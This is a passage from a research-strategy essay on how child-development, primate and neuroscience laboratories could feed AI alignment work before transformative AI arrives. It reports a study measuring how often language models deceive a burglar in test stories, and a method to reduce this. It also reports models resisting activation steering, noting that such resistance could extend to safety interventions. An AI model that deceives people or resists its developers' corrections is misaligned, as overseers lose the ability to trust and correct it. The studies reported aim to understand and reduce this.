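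| Collect new data | 1–10 years | High for well-documented recordings, low if everything depends on a later visit | Later researchers, human or AI | High |
| Develop theory | 3–18 months | Moderate, if the open questions are precise | Alignment researchers, designers of reward signals | High if somebody tests it |
| Move people into AI safety | 6–24 months | Moderate, because people keep their new skills | Developers, safety institutes | Moderate, because the old field loses them |

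Releasing existing data is quick, and little of the work is wasted if it stops early. If a field station has processed only 15 of its 40 years of notes when AI takes over research, those 15 years are still usable, whereas a half-built microscope produces no data. Most laboratories should therefore release the data they have first, use theory to work out what is missing, and then build or collect only what the archives can't supply.

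### Tools that spread too slowly

A good instrument speeds up every laboratory that adopts it, including those studying questions its inventors never considered. The Human Genome Project, for example, made most of its progress after better machines arrived. If transformative AI comes in the late 2030s, a better way to record from neurons could easily be more useful than any dataset made with today's equipment.

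But instruments for living tissue take years to spread. Scientists introduced expansion microscopy in 2015, and E11 Bio published PRISM, which depends on it, ten years later. A laboratory that adopts a new microscope has to buy parts, train staff and repeat the inventors' results before it learns anything new. By then, little of the three years is left for applying the findings to AI. AI may also soon make instruments much easier to design, so the wait calculation counts against starting that work now.

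Tools that are nearly ready are a better investment. Before paying for one, a funder could ask for a prototype that works in one laboratory and a second laboratory that has agreed to try it within six months. Software can spread even faster. Ethologists could help write a program that takes a test scenario for an AI model and generates matched controls, such as a version without the rule and a version without the temptation to break it. Writing it might take a few weeks, and people who test models could use it immediately.

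### Datasets that miss the point

Making recordings is one of the few plans worth pursuing whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, because AI can't make up for missed observations.

The main danger is collecting the wrong data. Suppose a team films 300 children following rules in a nursery, with a teacher always in the room. No later analysis of the recordings can show what those children do when they are alone. The team could have noticed this by analysing the first ten recordings before making the other 290.

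Documentation is urgent even when analysis isn't, because often the only people who know how the recordings were made are students who will leave within a few years. An outsider needs to know who was in the room, what the child had been told, when the camera was off and why the team chose to film at that moment.

Laboratories also need to ask for permission while they still have families' addresses. Parents who agreed to a university study may not want a company to train AI on videos of their children, and by 2029, when an AI system might use the recordings, some families may be impossible to find. If some parents refuse, the laboratory may be able to release measurements without the video.

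### Theory that nobody has tested

Theory costs little and can save years of fieldwork. In the nursery example, a theorist who suspected that children obey because they fear getting caught would have asked for recordings made while the teacher was out of the room.

Developers can act on a theory much faster than biologists can check it, though. Biologists still disagree about why domesticated animals have floppy ears, more than 60 years after Belyaev began breeding foxes. An engineer who read a confident account of how compassion works could turn it into a training method within a week. Theorists can reduce the risk of developers using a wrong theory by saying what result would make them abandon each proposal and publishing a test of it that somebody can run on a current model.

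### What nobody can measure later

Researchers can postpone most new observations, but some opportunities are disappearing, most obviously the chance to study childhood without AI. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI, with nearly a quarter using it every day.

Younger children have had less contact with generative AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) used data from a parental monitoring app on the devices of 6,488 young people between September 2024 and April 2025. About half of those aged 15 to 17 had opened a generative AI app, compared with 9% of those aged 8 and 9. The median user spent about 11 seconds a day on these apps.

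The data would have missed AI use on a parent's phone, so they may understate young children's exposure. Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025) describes an August 2024 survey in which nearly 40% of parents of five- to eight-year-olds said their child had used an app or device with AI for learning.

Researchers can still find children who don't use AI, but these children are becoming unusual. *The 50 Percent Problem* discusses a study in which only 19% of students had never used generative AI by June 2025. Students who avoid it may be more diligent or have stricter parents, so comparing them with everyone else can't isolate the effect of AI. The study also used results from before generative AI as a baseline, and older cohorts can provide a similar one. The children in the ABCD study, for example, were already teenagers when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and researchers had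 been measuring them for at least four years.

New studies can't recover that baseline. *The AI Century Study* sets out a plan by the American Institutes for Research to follow children and their families for 100 years, starting with the first generation to grow up with AI. The study will observe how they use AI without assigning anyone to use more or less. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) calls for better measures of children's thinking as they use AI. Researchers could add these measures to studies already in progress.

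These questions matter a great deal to parents and schools but very little to alignment. The clearest link is that developers use human judgements as a standard for AI. If children in 2030 have learned some of their moral ideas from chatbots, a developer who compares a model with them will partly be comparing it with older models. A team could cheaply reduce this problem by asking a few hundred children standard moral questions in 2027 and recording how much each child uses AI.

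Ageing cohorts are also irreplaceable. The members of Britain's oldest national birth cohort, born in March 1946, turned 80 this year. Visiting them again could teach doctors a lot about dementia but would hardly help anyone train an AI system. Retired field observers may be more useful, if their notes concern behaviour that alignment researchers care about. An afternoon's interview might be enough for an observer to explain the abbreviations in 30 years of notes.

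The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) will begin moving its last research chimpanzees from Texas to a sanctuary in Louisiana in early 2027, according to Newsroom America's *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center* (2026). Prada (2026) reports in *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* that there are 33 of them and that NIH ended its chimpanzee research more than a decade ago.

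Scientists could copy the Texas centre's records and film the groups before they leave, as long as this didn't disturb the animals, whose health already makes the journey risky. The films might show how captive chimpanzees cope with change, but they would add little to what alignment researchers could learn from chimpanzees elsewhere.

The US national primate research centres are a more important case. The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) reports that planners expected the centres to last 100 years, but after about 60 they face flat funding and growing political pressure. Such centres can have family and life-history records for their monkeys that go back generations. A macaque takes about four years to mature, so nobody could rebuild a colony by 2029.

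For alignment, the best thing to save might be the brains of monkeys whose social behaviour is already on record. When one of these monkeys dies naturally, staff could preserve its brain so that a later team could look for the circuits Byrnes describes. Staff would need to learn the right method and have the chemicals ready beforehand, because ordinary storage destroys the fine structure that brain mapping requires.

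### AE Studio's change of plan

AE Studio, a software consultancy founded in 2016, originally planned to spend its profits on brain–computer interfaces, which it hoped would make people intelligent and capable enough to solve problems such as alignment. It changed its priorities because it came to expect transformative AI sooner.

AE Studio says it began work on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in 2021. The company released open-source tools for other BCI developers and won a competition for analysing neural recordings. In 2022, as new versions of GPT appeared in quick succession, it concluded that BCIs were unlikely to make people more intelligent in time.

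Other supporters of neurotechnology gave similar estimates at about that time. They thought it would take 10 to 20 years of concerted effort before devices then in development might meaningfully help AI safety. Even 10 years would have meant waiting until about 2032.

That was not especially pessimistic, given that earlier devices took decades to win approval. Surgeons first implanted electrodes to restore hearing in 1957, and US regulators approved cochlear implants for adults in 1984. Doctors began implanting deep brain stimulators in the late 1960s, but regulators approved them for treating tremor only in 1997, after about 20 years of wanting trials that no company would run.

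Under a longer timeline, AE Studio could reasonably have continued its BCI work. If the LEAP experts' median of 2050 is right, BCIs ready between 2032 and 2042 would have been available for 8 to 18 years before AGI. It has also kept a version of the old plan, in which advanced AI would speed up BCI research and the BCIs would then enhance human alignment researchers.

The company's best-known alignment method starts from existing neuroscience. Some researchers think empathy depends on the brain representing oneself and others in partly the same way. Brain scans show more of this overlap in extreme altruists and less in people with psychopathic traits. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) tested whether increasing a similar overlap in language models would make them less deceptive.

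The researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one, the model wants to steal an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob wants to steal it and the model must suggest a room to him. They ran both sentences through the model, measured how much its internal activity differed, and adjusted the model to reduce the difference.

They then tested the models with a story in which Bob, a burglar, asks where to find an expensive object that the model wants for itself. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counted as deception. In another story, the model and Bob are rivals in a treasure hunt. The table shows how often the models deceived him.

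| Model | Burglar story, before | Burglar story, after | Treasure hunt, before | Treasure hunt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 0% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The fine-tuning took about 65 minutes in total, including five repetitions for each model, and slightly reduced the two larger models' general abilities.

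The smallest model's result on the treasure hunt suggests that it hadn't learned to be honest in general. Byrnes also doubted that the method had much to do with empathy. When a model is asked where it would send itself, the obvious answer is the room with the expensive object. If training makes the model treat Bob's question the same way, it will give the same answer.

The researchers replied that the training sentences didn't mention which object was in which room, and that the training pushed each case equally towards the other, so they had expected something like a mixture of honest and deceptive answers. But they accepted that they hadn't compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, or shown that it works reliably on other kinds of deception.

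AE Studio has also worked with Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models ordinary questions while steering them towards an irrelevant topic. The largest model sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. It did this in 3.8% of its answers, while each of the other models did so in less than 1%. When the researchers switched off 26 of the largest model's internal features, its rate fell to 2.8%.

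This matters to developers because a model that resists a harmful push might also resist one meant to make it safer. The UK AI Security Institute is paying for further work, according to AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*.

Neither project needed new brain data. The work on deception took a hypothesis from neuroscience, and the work on steering took little more than a comparison with human attention. Even so, AE Studio began working on self-other overlap in 2023 and did not publish these results until December 2024. A similar project would probably take a university group without a team of programmers at least as long.

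### Moving people instead of projects

Individual scientists can move into AI safety through fellowships. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pairs researchers from other fields with alignment mentors for about three months. Its first group, in 2022, had 20 fellows, including about four from neuroscience or cognitive science and three from biology. The organisers judged that at least six to ten fellows made interesting progress, for instance on how brains shape their own rewards. They also judged that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12.

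They also acknowledged that fellows wrote up too little of their work during the programme, partly because academic careers encourage people to wait until they have a full paper. Fellows who tried to apply biology to current AI often didn't know enough machine learning.

By 2024 PIBBSS had more finished work. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the features that sparse autoencoders identify in language models and found that they don't occur independently. Six of eight mentors rated their projects' outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher. But none of the 12 projects studied children or animals.

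PIBBSS also supported Adam Shai, who trained as a neuroscientist. In 2024 Shai and his colleagues showed that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can represent its uncertainty about the source of its data as a geometric pattern. They used mathematics from physics to predict the pattern. Like Clarke, Shai brought his scientific training to alignment more than findings from neuroscience.

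Animal researchers have made similar moves. ERA, another AI safety fellowship, lists Ben Slater in *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*. He had worked on the Animal-AI tests, and his project on how language models use an understanding of other minds to manipulate people is close to comparative psychology. Adam Dionne, who studies collective behaviour in ants and centipedes, worked on safety frameworks for future AI companies.

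Larger programmes report more results. MATS, which trains alignment researchers from many backgrounds, says its 446 fellows have co-written more than 150 papers and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Such figures can depend heavily on who replies. In a 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents worked on alignment, but only 46% of alumni replied. If none of the rest worked on alignment, the share among all alumni would have been 36%. The survey also can't show how many would have joined the field without MATS.

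Someone who retrains now will also have to compete with AI. Anthropic used automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems, to try to fix ten known failures in AI models, and gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best AI methods beat theirs, and giving the AI human ideas to start from didn't improve its results.

Eight hours is a short time for a person, and somebody had already defined each failure and how to measure it. Still, a primatologist probably shouldn't spend 2027 becoming an average machine learning engineer. They could contribute more by looking for failures that nobody has defined, or by noticing when a test measures the wrong thing. They could start by advising one developer part-time while keeping their job.

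A fellowship is a reasonable next step if that goes well. Applications for the current PIBBSS group, in Cape Town, closed in July 2026, and the fellowship ends about seven months later, in February 2027. Anyone among the last people who can read a field station's notes should document them before leaving.

### A 36-month schedule

A hypothetical child development laboratory has six staff and 400 hours of recordings of three- to six-year-olds. In January 2027, it starts a project to learn why some children follow rules when alone and to turn its findings into tests for AI models. Over three years, its staff could spend 70 of their 216 person-months on the old recordings, 50 on AI tests, 60 on new observations, 20 on theory and 16 on a final handoff.

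| Period | Main work | When to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | Catalogue the recordings, ask families for wider consent and ask developers what they could use | If fewer than 50 hours show children alone, release the recordings but drop the re-analysis |
| April–June 2027 | Write 20 test scenarios with controls and run them on current AI models | If no developer or safety institute wants the results, revise the tests once, then drop them |
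| July–December 2027 | Label the recordings with AI, release them in batches, write down two competing explanations and recruit new families | If the old recordings already favour one explanation clearly, cancel the new observations |
| January–December 2028 | Visit 120 children twice, six months apart, and release the data after each round | If neither round helps to separate the explanations, stop collecting |
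| January–June 2029 | Make a third visit and update the AI tests | If the new data don't suggest a better AI test, skip the update and start the handoff early |
| July–December 2029 | Complete the handoff, including known errors and unanswered questions | If transformative AI still looks years away, keep following the children |

The new study would include 30 children at each age from three to six. Researchers would watch each child follow the same kind of rule, first with an adult in the room and then alone. Comparing each child's behavior in the two situations removes much of the variation between children, so the laboratory would need fewer families than with separate groups.

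In the second half of 2027, staff should check the AI's labels against a sample that two people have labelled independently. If the AI disagrees with the two people much more often than they disagree with each other, the laboratory should label a smaller set by hand, so that it doesn't risk spending 2028 testing explanations of behaviour that never happened.

The laboratory would need money for the new visits by late 2027. UK AISI is one of the more likely funders, because it has funded 60 alignment projects and wants ideas and tools from different fields. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to complete a full application, and the institute aimed to decide three to five weeks later. That is much faster than the year in the earlier example of a rule-keeping study. But the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small laboratory would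 need its university to cover the first bills.

UK AISI offered grants of up to £1 million through *The Alignment Project*, which is now closed. The institute expects to offer other academic grants, but these may not suit the laboratory, so it should approach several funders. If the laboratory has no funding by December 2027, it should drop the new visits and spend the 60 person-months planned for them on the recordings and AI tests.

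The laboratory should also be ready to abandon these dates. If credible evaluators report that AI is doing most of the research at a leading company, staff should stop labelling and write down everything that only they know, such as what a researcher whispered to a child before the camera started. If governments agree on an enforceable slowdown, the laboratory could recruit younger children and plan a ten-year study.

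Other laboratories would need a different order. An ethology group whose field site is closing should film first and catalogue later. A brain-mapping team should decide by mid-2028 whether its method works on a large enough block of tissue. If it doesn't, the team could use the remaining 18 months to document its failed attempts and finish a smaller map.

The child development laboratory should decide in early 2029, rather than in the last month, whether to continue. If transformative AI still looks distant then, the laboratory should apply for money to follow the children into adolescence. By December 2029, the children who were three at the first visit will be four or five, and some of their families will have moved.
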